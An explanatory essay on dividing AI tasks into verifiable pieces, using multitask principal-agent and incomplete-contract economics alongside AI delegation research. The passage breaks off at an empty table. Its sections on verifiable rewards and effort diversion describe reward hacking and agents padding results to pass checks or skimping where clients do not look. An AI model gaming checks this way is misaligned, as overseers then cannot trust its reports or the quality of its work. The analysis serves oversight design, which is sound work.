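# Splitting AI work into checkable pieces: does the quality of the whole suffer?

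## What does it mean to split AI work into checkable pieces?

Splitting AI work into checkable pieces means dividing a large task into smaller ones, each with a result that a person or a program can test, and then combining the results. People who design oversight for AI systems like this method because many of the tasks they would give to AI are hard to judge as a whole. For example, an expert may take a week to decide whether a forty-page strategy is good, and may still be wrong.

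Much of the vocabulary comes from economics. The *principal* is whoever wants the work done, whether a client, an employer, a developer, or an AI system that passes on part of its own job. The *agent* is whoever does the work for a principal, and may also be a person, a firm or an AI system. *Decomposition* means dividing the task. A *check* is any test or rule used to decide whether to accept or reward a piece of work.

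Suppose a government department asks AI agents to write a policy brief on whether to subsidise home insulation. It splits the job into finding sources, summarising each one, verifying the citations and meeting the required format. Each piece can be checked. The department can ask for twenty studies from the past ten years and count them, then compare each summary with its study. A program can confirm that each citation leads to a real document containing the cited figure, and that the brief keeps to four pages with the right headings.

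The department wants sound advice, but none of these checks tests for that. For example, all twenty studies might cover owner-occupied houses, while the department is mainly worried about draughty rented flats, where the landlord would pay for the insulation and the tenant pays the heating bill. The recommendation could still be wrong for the tenants even if the sources are real, the summaries accurate and the layout perfect.

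Economists call a quality *contractible* if the parties can state it in advance and verify it well enough to tie payment or reward to it. The page limit is contractible. The soundness of the advice is a *non-contractible quality*: the department values it but cannot specify or verify it well enough to reward it directly. Soundness is also part of the *quality of the whole*, which is how well the combined result serves the principal's purpose, including how its pieces fit together. Whether a quality is contractible depends partly on money and time. A panel of housing economists could give an opinion on the brief, and in ten years the heating bills would provide some evidence, but the department has to decide this month whether to accept the brief.

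### Why divide the work

In a 2019 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, imagined experts, human or machine, who care only about the score the asker gives their answers. The asker often can't judge the outcome, which may be ten years away, or follow all the reasoning, because the experts know more. Stuhlmüller proposed looking for smaller questions whose answers the asker can check. For example, "Should I get laser eye surgery?" is too big, but the asker can read the ten most relevant Reddit posts and check which factors they discuss.

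Smaller questions are also cheaper to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained an OpenAI model to summarise novels by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries, up to the whole book. If people had needed to read each novel before writing or rating a summary, every data point would have cost over 50 times as much. The tree of summaries also made faults easier to locate, because a reader who doubted an isolated fact could trace it back to the original passage. In the insulation brief, a reader could trace a wrong cost figure to one summary and the agent that wrote it. Splitting the work also saves time, because twenty agents can summarise twenty studies at once, although the citation check has to wait for their text.

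### Four forms of decomposition

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose *contract-first decomposition*. A person or AI agent delegates a task only if they can verify the result precisely, and otherwise divides the task further. The three have in mind a market where AI agents hire one another, and sometimes people, and payment depends on the check.

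*Factored cognition* means answering a hard question through many small ones, each handled by someone who doesn't need to know the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate parts of it to up to 100 fast copies of yourself. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, which makes 10,000 at the second level. The puzzle is which questions you still couldn't answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applies the idea to a language model. The model writes a list of sub-questions, answers those that depend on no others, copies the answers into the remaining questions, and repeats this until it can answer the original. Ought also used the method to judge answers. In one experiment, people had to choose between two accounts of an article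 they had not read, about a wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. They used sub-questions to narrow the dispute until they were comparing two short quotations.

A developer can also *reward each reasoning step* while training a model, instead of rewarding only the final answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported better results in mathematics from doing so. The comparison in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) is with a teacher who points to line 3 and tells the pupil that the logic broke down there. A reward for the final answer alone gives no such location. Step rewards have a price, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026): they are harder to collect, and easier to exploit if the developer specifies them badly. In a recent version, *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), a program extracts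 the separate claims from a model's reasoning, tests each against rules or known results, and adds up the scores:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each r is the score for one kind of claim, between 0 and 1, and the weights w sum to 1. Scored the same way, with four equal weights, the insulation brief would get 0.95 if it scored 1 for sources, citations and format and 0.8 for the summaries. The quality of its advice would not affect the total, because the sum has no term for it.

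*Training on automatically verifiable results* bases the reward on a program that checks whether a result is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal proofs, factual questions and games as suitable fields. Developers divide the work by choosing tasks that come with a check and leaving out the others, so they don't have to split any single task. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe substantial gains in mathematics and code, and much more difficulty with open-ended work, where reliable rewards are scarce. Even in suitable fields, many checks test only necessary conditions, so a pass shows only that the check found none of the faults it tests for, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. If a check accepts some wrong answers, training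 can push a model toward *reward hacking*, or scoring well on the check without doing what it is meant to ensure. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls.

### The contract-first rule, step by step

Of the four, only the contract-first rule covers what a principal should do with work it cannot check. The principal first asks how hard the result would be to verify. Tomašev and colleagues place mathematical proofs and formally verified code at the easy end and open-ended research at the hard end. A policy brief is roughly open-ended research.

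If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the principal divides the task, and keeps dividing the parts until the available agents can check each one, for example with a formal proof or a unit test (a small automatic test of one piece of code). It also decides which parts need a person. Then it draws up several plans, gets estimates of the success rate, cost and duration of each, picks one and keeps the others in case circumstances change.

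The contract specifies the evidence of completion before any work starts. In a sample protocol from the paper, the principal demands a signed log of unit tests and a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. An agent that cannot produce this evidence must decline the job. When the work arrives, the principal runs the check, releases the payment from escrow and issues a signed receipt that counts toward the agent's reputation. The same pattern applies to chains of delegation. If A hires B and B hires C, B checks C's work, and A checks both B's own work and whether B checked C properly.

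Contracting adds overhead, so the paper exempts short, low-stakes, predictable tasks for which that overhead would outweigh the value of the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose a design but report no trial of it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) have since adopted the rule in *DelegateEval*, a proposal for evaluating platforms on which people's AI agents serve outside clients. They have no results yet either, but they caution that completing a task does not by itself show that the agent handled it well.

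### The rule applied to the policy brief

Here is one way to apply the rule to the insulation brief. It adds a separate task for the recommendation, which the department's four pieces left out.

| Task | Available check | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Write the brief | None that is precise | Divide |
| Find twenty sources | Count them, confirm the dates | Delegate |
| Summarise each source | Compare with the study | Delegate |
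| Verify the citations | Look up each document | Delegate |
| Meet the format | Run a layout program | Delegate |
| Recommend a policy | None that is precise | Divide |
| Work out the cost of each option | Recalculate from the cited figures | Delegate |
| Decide how much cost, warmth and fairness should count | None that is precise | Divide |

Splitting does not make the task in the last row fully checkable. The department could split it into listing the criteria and giving each a number. A program could then confirm that the numbers add up to one, but not that they are the right numbers or that the list of criteria is complete. Each round of splitting separates out something checkable and leaves a smaller task that still requires judgement.

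The rule has no instruction for a task that keeps failing the test. The department could substitute a proxy, such as requiring the recommendation to cite at least three of the summaries, but the task would then pass without the advice being any better. The wider framework of Tomašev and colleagues has more sensible options: a person who supplies the value judgements, an outside auditor, and a panel that settles disputes. But these are more exceptions to the rule than applications of it. A panel's ruling, for example, is not precise verification. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that people may disagree about subjective work even with precise rubrics, and that errors may surface long after a task has closed.

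Leaving the hard part to a person can also give them less to decide than it seems to. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a system in which a model divides a question, suggests answers to the parts it is confident about and leaves the rest to a human rater. On one of their datasets, the model had already filled in 96% of the sub-questions, so the raters mostly reviewed its answers. An official who nominally decides the recommendation could also end up mostly reviewing a model's answers.

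The rule has a second problem, which better checks on the pieces would not solve. An *integrator*, the person, firm or AI system responsible for making the pieces work together, still has to produce the brief, which is what failed the test in the first row. In mathematics this need not matter, because a proof is valid if every step in it is valid, but sound pieces don't guarantee sound advice. Tomašev and colleagues hold each agent accountable for the whole of the task it accepts, which settles whom to blame for a bad brief but gives the department no way to recognise one. Wu and colleagues, who worked on a task that divides much more naturally, left open how far ordinary tasks can be split at all.

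### Effort diversion and pieces that do not add up

The brief can go wrong in two ways, with different causes. One is *effort diversion*, a shift of effort from the unrewarded parts of a job to the rewarded ones. Say the agent looking for sources has nineteen studies and a little time left. It could search for evidence on rented flats, which might take all of that time and turn up nothing, or it could add the first recent study it finds and reach twenty. If only the count earns a reward, it has a reason to pad the list. Economists have a formal model of this choice, and contract theorists have begun to analyze AI providers in similar terms. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* warns that thorough inspection is expensive and cheap measures are unreliable, which can tempt providers to do worse work where the client does not look.

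The other loss can occur even when every agent works honestly. Nobody mentioned tenants to the agent looking for sources, so it returns the best insulation studies it can find. The agents writing summaries report each study faithfully. But no agent has both the department's problem and all twenty studies in view, so none can see that the landlord would pay while the tenant saves. Wu and colleagues describe a similar risk in summarizing novels, where a slow build-up of love or resentment may consist of details too minor for any chapter summary.

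These are separate problems. If the agents were replaced with others who cared about the tenants as much as the department does, but the work were divided the same way, effort diversion would stop, but each agent would still see only a fragment. If a single agent that knew about the tenants did the whole job and was still rewarded by the four checks, it would have a reason to pad the list even though nothing was hidden from it by the division of work. Readers often can't tell from the finished brief which problem occurred, because twenty studies of owner-occupied houses look the same whether an agent padded the list or didn't know about the tenants.

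## Why does rewarding the measurable part draw effort from the rest?

An agent that pads a list of studies to reach twenty is responding to a reward that covers only part of its job. Economists long studied incentives with models in which the agent had a single task. In those models, a stronger reward could only produce more of that task, and the main argument against it was risk, because pay tied to results depends partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an agent with several tasks. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good, objective measures of output.

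Their main example was a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents favoured a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in order to drill the basic skills that appear on standardised tests. In the model, either side can be right, depending mainly on whether work on one task makes the other harder or easier for the teacher.

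### How the model works

Let t₁ be the agent's effort on a task the principal can measure, and t₂ its effort on one the principal can't. (The full model allows any number of tasks and measures.) The two efforts bring the principal a benefit B and cost the agent C. The cost depends on both efforts together, so an hour spent on one task can make the next hour on the other more tiring or harder to find.

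The principal doesn't see t₁ itself. It sees a measure, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is a random error with variance σ². A test score, for example, depends on the teaching but also on which questions happened to come up. Pay is a straight-line function of the measure:

pay = fixed sum + a × x

The number a is the strength of the reward. When a = 0, the agent receives a fixed wage. Incentives are *weak* when a is zero or small, so pay depends little or not at all on measured results.

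The agent dislikes risk, so an uncertain income is worth less to it than its average. In the model the difference is ½ra²σ², where r stands for how strongly the agent dislikes risk. Doubling the reward quadruples this loss. The principal has to compensate the agent for it, as well as for the effort, or the agent will turn down the job. The best contract therefore makes the following as large as possible, given that the agent chooses its own efforts:

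B − C − ½ra²σ²

The fixed sum does not appear, because it only settles how the two share the gains.

The choice of straight-line pay has support from an earlier paper. In 1987, Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that it is the best kind of pay for an agent who works continuously over a period and watches the results accumulate. They thought it suited piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

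Unlike most models of the time, theirs also allows for people who do some work without a reward. A worker may enjoy the job up to a point and need an incentive only beyond it. This is a form of *internalised concern*, an agent's readiness to do the unrewarded parts of the work well. It may come from motivation in people or from training in AI.

### An example with two tasks

In the insulation brief, t₁ could be the effort an agent spends finding studies that count toward the twenty, and t₂ the effort it spends considering whether they fit the department's problem. Suppose the cost is

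C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + 0.5t₁t₂

*Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) uses a cost of the same form, with an adjustable number in place of the 0.5. Because of the last term, effort on either task raises the cost of effort on the other, so the tasks compete. Suppose also that the agent has an internalised concern for the work, worth 1 per unit of effort on either task, and that the principal adds a reward of *a* per unit of t₁. This example leaves out risk for now.

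The agent keeps adding effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

t₁ + 0.5t₂ = 1 + a

t₂ + 0.5t₁ = 1

The reward appears only in the first equation, but the second gives t₂ = 1 − 0.5t₁, so every unit of effort the reward adds to the measured task takes half a unit from the other. Solving the two equations gives t₁ = (2 + 4a)/3 and t₂ = (2 − 2a)/3, as long as a is no more than 1. Suppose the whole is worth 2√(t₁t₂) to the principal, so that either effort is worthless without the other.

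| Reward a | Measured effort t₁ | Unmeasured effort t₂ | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

A small reward increases the value because measured effort rises twice as fast as unmeasured effort (t₂) falls, while the two are still similar in size. As t₂ becomes scarce, each further loss of it does more harm. The value peaks at a = 0.25, returns to its starting level at a = 0.5, and falls to zero at a = 1.

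Meanwhile, the measured result triples. Total effort also rises, from 1.33 to 2, so the agent is not slacking at any point. A principal who looked only at the check would conclude that each increase in the reward had worked and would probably raise it again.

These figures leave out the burden of the effort on the agent, net of the satisfaction it takes in the work. Including this net burden, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model does, lowers the best reward from 0.25 to about 0.16.

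Many checks are pass-or-fail, with a single payment for reaching a threshold. The agent then has no reason to go past the threshold, which limits the diversion of effort, but the second equation still holds. If the check requires t₁ = 1, the agent does exactly that much and sets t₂ to 0.5, as it would with a reward of 0.25 per unit. A payment of just over 0.04 is enough to induce this. If the check requires t₁ = 2, a payment of about 0.67 is enough, and the agent puts no effort into the other task. A demanding check on one part of the job can therefore do as much harm as a high rate of pay.

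### When the tasks help each other

Whether the reward draws effort from the unmeasured task depends on the sign of the last term in the cost. Suppose the term is −0.5t₁t₂, so that work on one task makes the other easier. For example, an agent that has read twenty studies closely to summarise them can more easily notice that none covers rented flats. With no reward, both efforts are now 2 and the whole is worth 4. A reward of 0.5 on the measured task raises effort to 2.67 on that task and 2.33 on the unmeasured one, and the value to 4.99. A reward of 1 raises the value to 5.96. The agent puts more effort into the unmeasured task at each step, although it earns nothing extra for it.

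So supporters of test-based pay would have a good case if drilling basic skills made it easier for a teacher to teach the higher ones. The teacher reacts to how hard the work is for them, not to whether pupils need both kinds of skill. In the example, the value of the whole depends completely on both efforts, but that doesn't stop the agent from dropping one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom express this in a formula for the best reward when one of two tasks has no measure:

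a = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each effort is worth to the principal. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets more costly as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ how much work on one task raises the cost of the next unit of the other. With the original cost, where the tasks compete, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is 0.5, so the formula shrinks to

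a = (B₁ − 0.5B₂) / (1 + 0.75rσ²)

The numerator is the gain from another unit of measured work, minus the half unit of other work it displaces. The denominator reflects the cost of risk. Raising rσ² from 0 to 1 lowers the best reward in the example from 0.16 to 0.13.

The numerator can be negative. If the whole is worth t₁ + 3t₂, then B₁ is 1 and half of B₂ is 1.5, which makes the numerator −0.5. Any reward on t₁ then lowers the value, from 2.67 with no reward to 2 at a = 1. In theory, the principal should pay the agent to do less of a useful task. But the agent could collect that payment by spoiling its own measured results. If this takes no effort, the principal's best choice is to pay no reward, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

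### When a fixed wage is best

The more the tasks draw on the same pool of time, the smaller the reward needed to harm the whole. If the 0.5 in the cost function is 0.9 instead, a reward of 0.11 is enough to reduce the unmeasured effort to zero, and the whole is most valuable at a reward of about 0.006.

Most of Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper concerns the limiting case in which the agent cares how much it works in total but not how it divides its effort between tasks. Any reward for one task, however small, then leads the agent to put all its effort into that task. They apply this to home remodelling. A homeowner can easily tell whether the builder finished on time, but courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice are hard to measure. If these are essential, a bonus for punctuality defeats its purpose, because the builder works only on finishing on time and neglects the rest. With a fixed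 price, the builder is willing to work up to a point and to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The fixed price is therefore the best contract in the model, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why bonuses for timely completion are rare in home remodelling and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor the quality of the work. They also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would make a completion date meaningless.

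An agent who dislikes every minute of the work would take a fixed wage and do nothing, so the result requires some internalised concern for the work. It doesn't require aversion to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their analysis would also hold for an agent indifferent to risk, if the principal could not observe the benefit well enough to base pay on it. This is fortunate, because the evidence for the risk part of the theory is poor. If risk were the main reason for weak incentives, firms in more uncertain environments should use less performance pay, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that empirical research has given this prediction little support.

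The principal can also protect the unmeasured task without changing the reward, by making other uses of the agent's time less attractive. In the model, employers should restrict personal business most tightly in jobs where performance is hard to measure. An official on a fixed wage therefore gets more rules than a salesperson, whose commission is already a reason to spend the afternoon selling.

Ownership is another way to balance incentives. When Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their outlets and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder. Managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit. A franchisee owns the long-term value of the business and loses money by running it down, so the company can safely give franchisees strong incentives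 to sell. A salaried manager with the same incentives might let the equipment and the goodwill deteriorate.

Competition for workers may keep a principal from using the reward it knows is best. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, firms compete for workers who differ in their productivity on the measured task, which only the workers themselves know. A high fixed salary would attract everyone, while a high bonus rate with a modest salary appeals mainly to people who expect to earn the bonus. Under perfect competition, firms therefore offer their most productive workers a bonus rate above the level that would be best for workers and firms together, and those workers neglect the unmeasured task. If firms could observe talent directly, competition would raise only the fixed part of pay.

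### How far a measure points in the wrong direction

Besides missing some useful work, a measure can go up for reasons unrelated to what the principal wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving test answers to her geography students to improve her own performance rating. In papers published in 1992 and 2002, the Harvard economist George Baker found a way to express how distorted a measure is.

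Baker's approach represents what the principal values and what the measure records as two arrows. If value is f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ and the measure is g₁t₁ + g₂t₂, the arrow f = (f₁, f₂) points toward the mix of efforts the principal wants, and the arrow g = (g₁, g₂) points toward the mix the measure rewards. The angle θ between the two arrows is the distortion.

In the simplest version the agent has no internalised concern and its cost is ½(t₁² + t₂²), with no term that makes the tasks compete. With a reward of a per point on the measure, it chooses t₁ = ag₁ and t₂ = ag₂. The reward decides how far the agent travels along g, but it can't change the direction. Value minus cost comes to

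a(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½a²(g₁² + g₂²)

which is largest when

a = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (length of f / length of g) × cos θ

The ratio of lengths only adjusts for units, such as marking a test out of 100 instead of 10. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls to 0 when they are at right angles, where the best reward is zero. Even with the best reward, the principal and agent together get only cos²θ of the gain that an undistorted measure would bring.

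Suppose t₁ is teaching and t₂ is leaking answers. Only teaching has value, so f is (1, 0). If an hour of each raises test scores by the same amount, g is (1, 1), the angle is 45 degrees, the best reward is 0.5 and half of the possible gain is lost. If leaking raises scores three times as fast as teaching, g is (1, 3), the angle is about 72 degrees, the best reward is 0.1 and nine tenths of the possible gain is lost.

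A better check is worth as much as it adds to the gain. If strict supervision of the exam brought g back from (1, 3) to (1, 1), the gain would rise from 0.05 to 0.25, so the supervision would be worth paying for if it cost less than 0.20. The principal could also add a measure that responds to teaching but not to leaked answers.

Distortion is separate from noise. If the measure is noisy and the agent dislikes risk, the denominator of the formula becomes g₁² + g₂² + rσ², and the best reward falls further. Removing the noise doesn't change the angle. For example, a program can count the studies in the insulation brief without error, but the count still goes up by one when the agent adds a useless study.

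Baker's angle is also different from competition between tasks. Suppose both tasks are valuable and the measure covers only the first, so that f is (1, 1) and g is (1, 0). The angle is again 45 degrees, and half of the possible gain is lost because nobody works on the second task. But the best reward is 1, the full value of the measured work. The tasks don't compete and the worker has no concern for the second one, so a strong reward on the first takes no effort away from it. An incomplete measure calls for a weaker reward only if the reward draws effort away from what the measure misses.

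### How splitting the work can protect the unmeasured part

If the harm comes from tasks competing for one agent's effort, a principal can try giving the tasks to different agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed this for two identical agents and a large number of small tasks, some easier to measure than others. They found that each task should have only one agent responsible for it, because rewarding two agents for the same task exposes both to its risk. One agent should get all the tasks that are easiest to measure, and the other all the hardest. The agent with the easy-to-measure tasks should get stronger rewards and work harder than the other, even though nothing distinguishes the two beforehand.

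This is an argument for decomposition. In the two-task example, suppose one agent takes the measured task with a reward of 0.5 and a second takes the unmeasured task for a fixed wage, each with the same internalised concern as before. The first agent sets t₁ at 1.5, and the second sets t₂ at 1, whatever the first one earns. The whole is worth 2.45, compared with 1.33 when one agent did both tasks for the same reward.

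Part of that improvement comes from having a second agent, whom the principal also has to pay. A fairer comparison includes two agents who each do some of both tasks.

| Reward a | One agent, both tasks | Two agents, both tasks each | Two agents, one task each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 |

Splitting the work by measurability makes strong rewards safe to use. At a = 1, the two specialists still produce something of value, while the two generalists do not. At the weaker rewards, however, the generalists do better because the cost function assigns a lower cost to doing a moderate amount of both tasks than to doing a lot of one, an advantage that specialists lose.

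Specialists produce more than generalists when the tasks compete more closely. With 0.9 instead of 0.5 in the cost function, two generalists without a reward produce 2.11, and a reward can hardly improve on that, since a reward of 0.11 already drives their unmeasured effort to zero. Two specialists with a reward of 0.5 still produce 2.45. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed the extreme case, in which only total effort matters, and separating the tasks helps most there. If a reward diverts only a little effort, paying two generalists a flat fee may be better.

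Holmstrom and Milgrom called their analysis of job design a first pass and listed several reasons for caution. One was that they had assumed the principal can group tasks however it likes. A factory worker can always trade attention to detail for speed, so the principal can't assign speed to one person and care to another. The insulation brief has the same difficulty, because the agent that decides whether a study belongs on the list has to judge its relevance while reading it. A second agent could judge relevance afterwards, but only by reading the studies again.

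Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, disputes this result. In his model, having several agents share a poorly measured task can be best, and joint accountability can be better when multitask problems are severe or risk matters little. So the theory itself does not always recommend separation.

The value in the example also depends only on how much effort each task receives, not on who supplies it. This leaves out the loss that arises when agents work in good faith but none sees enough of the work to notice a problem. If a separate agent handles relevance, the reward no longer draws effort away from it, but that agent may still not know about the tenants.

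### Who takes the unmeasured task

The second agent's fixed wage gives it no reason to make an effort. It supplies t₂ = 1 only because it has an internalised concern of 1. If the concern were 0.25, it would supply 0.25 and the whole would be worth 1.22, less than one unrewarded agent produced alone. With no concern, the whole would be worth nothing, however well the first agent did the measured task. The principal therefore has to choose this agent for its concern, but usually can't measure that either.

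Choosing agents in this way can sometimes remove the need to split the work. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows that a firm does best to hire managers whose preferences lean toward whatever it measures poorly. These managers are less likely to neglect the poorly measured work, so the firm can strongly reward measured results. That could explain why some companies committed to environmental and social goals hire chief executives who care about those goals but base little of their pay on meeting them.

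The same thing works in the two-task example. If a single agent has a reward of 0.5 on the measured task and its concern for the unmeasured task rises from 1 to 1.5, the pull toward each task is 1.5. The agent then puts 1 into both, and the whole is worth 2 instead of 1.33. Without the reward, this agent would be a poor match for the principal because it cares too much about the unmeasured task, but the reward corrects for this by raising the pull toward the measured task.

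### What the contract-first rule does with it

The contract-first rule also splits work into easy-to-check and hard-to-check parts, but it doesn't allow for the second agent. Tomašev and colleagues require that a task be delegated only if its outcome can be precisely verified. Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution requires the principal to delegate a task that fails this condition to an agent who has weak incentives but will do it well for other reasons. Under the rule, the principal may delegate t₁ but has to keep dividing t₂.

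If the principal separates out a few more checkable pieces and still has a remainder, it could do that part itself instead of giving it to a second agent. The principal undoubtedly cares about the result, and this works well if it has the time and the knowledge. Often, though, it delegated the job because it lacked one or the other.

If nobody takes on the remaining work, it gets only the effort that agents have left after working on the checkable pieces. Those agents are in the same position as the single agent with both tasks, where a small reward for the checkable work helps a little but a strong one leaves no effort for the rest. Tomašev and colleagues intend the rewards to be strong. Their contracts tie payment and reputation to each check and include automated penalties for any breach.

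If the remainder had a proxy check, such as a requirement to cite three summaries, the result would depend on Baker's angle. That angle is probably wide, because padding the recommendation with citations takes little effort.

There is still a reasonable case for the rule, because Tomašev and colleagues are designing for a market in which agents may never have dealt with each other before. A principal may be unable to tell which agents care about the work, and a flat fee for something nobody can check would attract agents who intend to do nothing. Agents who don't care would leave the unmeasured task undone under either arrangement, and the rule at least saves the fee.

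But the same paper describes the option that the rule excludes. Under its classification of tasks, work that is hard to verify requires either highly trusted agents or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. Trusting an agent includes believing that it will follow a principal's implicit intent as well as its explicit constraints. Hiring a trusted agent for a flat fee is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for work that is hard to measure. The paper's exemption for short, low-stakes tasks would not let the department hire such an agent for the recommendation.

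Li and colleagues restate the rule slightly more loosely, allowing suitable forms of verification other than automated tests and formal proofs. The principal must still decide beforehand how the agent will show that it has finished. Suppose the department paid a housing specialist a flat fee to read all twenty studies with the tenants in mind. The specialist might report that the evidence didn't fit the problem and that the department should look again. That would be the most useful sentence in the brief, but it would be hard to specify beforehand what test it should pass.

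## What happens to qualities that a contract cannot name?

The department would have had trouble writing the housing specialist's warning into a contract, because nobody knew at the start that the studies would miss the tenants. This problem doesn't arise in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where contracts cover everything that can happen and the principal's only difficulty is that it can't measure all of the agent's effort. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), starts instead from the observation that real contracts are vague and omit things that matter.

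### Why contracts have gaps

Some gaps in contracts arise because the parties can't foresee which qualities will matter. Hart's example is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a contract fixing the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain too many impurities for the parties to list them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. Because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive, the mine can then demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, a problem economists call *hold-up*.

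Other gaps arise because a quality can't be proved to an outsider. An official and a consultant may both know that a brief is thoughtless, but an arbitrator who knows nothing about housing can't tell this from its four tidy pages. Economists call such a quality observable but not verifiable, and the parties can't tie payment to it. *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Aghion and Holden, 2011) mentions both sources of gaps and attributes the first to the limits of human reasoning.

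The right to decide what a contract leaves open is called the *residual control right*. Grossman and Hart distinguished it from the specific rights that a contract lists, and described ownership as the purchase of all the residual rights over an asset (*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, 1986). For example, if no term covers the speed of a production line, the owner of the factory chooses it (*An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm*).

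If the power plant buys the mine, it can order the manager to dig low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses. But a manager with an idea for running the mine more cheaply now needs the plant's permission, and the plant can demand a share of the gain, so the manager has less reason to look for ideas. When one party buys residual rights, another always loses them, so ownership has a drawback whoever holds it. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), by Hart and John Moore, adds that an owner can dismiss individual workers, while a client can only stop dealing with the whole firm.

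### The contractor and the employee

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used these ideas to ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. Their main application was prisons. One manager runs the prison, either as a government employee or as a contractor who controls the building. The two sides agree on a basic service and a price. The manager can then put effort e into finding ways to cut costs and effort i into finding ways to improve quality:

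benefit to society = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

cost of the service = C₀ − c(e)

Here c(e) is the money saved and b(e) is the resulting loss of quality. For instance, a manager might save money by hiring cheaper guards who are worse at handling violence. The last term, β(i), is the gain from ideas about quality, net of the cost of carrying them out. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1.

The basic contract is vague enough that acting on either kind of idea doesn't breach it. Both sides can see the efforts and their effects but can't prove them to a court, so they can't tie pay to either. This assumption also rules out reimbursing the contractor's actual costs, which is common in procurement. Once the ideas exist, the two sides can renegotiate and split any gain equally. The gain depends on what would happen without a new agreement, and therefore on who holds the residual control rights.

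A contractor can cut costs without asking anyone. Because the price is fixed, the contractor keeps the whole saving, c(e), and the government bears the whole loss of quality, b(e). But the government will pay extra for a quality improvement outside the contract only if the two sides sign a new one, and they then split the gain, β(i), equally.

An employee needs the government's approval for both kinds of idea. Once the government knows of an idea, it can hire someone else to carry out some of it. Let λ be the share of the gains that requires the original employee. The two sides bargain only over that share and split it equally, so the employee gets λ/2 of the net gain c(e) − b(e) + β(i).

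Each manager adds effort until the next unit brings in exactly what it costs. In the table, a prime (′) marks the effect of one more unit of effort. An ideal planner is someone who could dictate both efforts.

| Who decides | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Employee | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

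The contractor's first condition does not include b, so contractors cut costs too much. They also put too little effort into improving quality. Employees do too little to cut costs or improve quality. They put less effort into quality than contractors do, unless λ is 1, when the effort is equal. Costs are always lower with a contractor, but quality can be higher or lower, because contractors do more to improve it but also damage it more by cutting costs.

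### An example with numbers

Suppose c(e) = 2√e and β(i) = 2√i, and each saving lowers quality by a fixed fraction θ of the amount saved, so b(e) = θ × c(e). Suppose also that the government can use half of an employee's ideas without that employee, so λ = 0.5.

The contractor's conditions become 1/√e = 1 and 1/(2√i) = 1, which give e = 1 and i = 0.25 for any θ. The employee receives a quarter of every net gain, so √e = (1 − θ)/4 and √i = 1/4. The planner sets √e = 1 − θ and i = 1. The surplus is the saving plus the change in quality, minus the effort. This is 1.75 − 2θ with the contractor and 0.4375 × (1 + (1 − θ)²) with the employee. Because of rounding, some rows below are off by 0.01.

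| θ | Who decides | Saving | Change in quality | Effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
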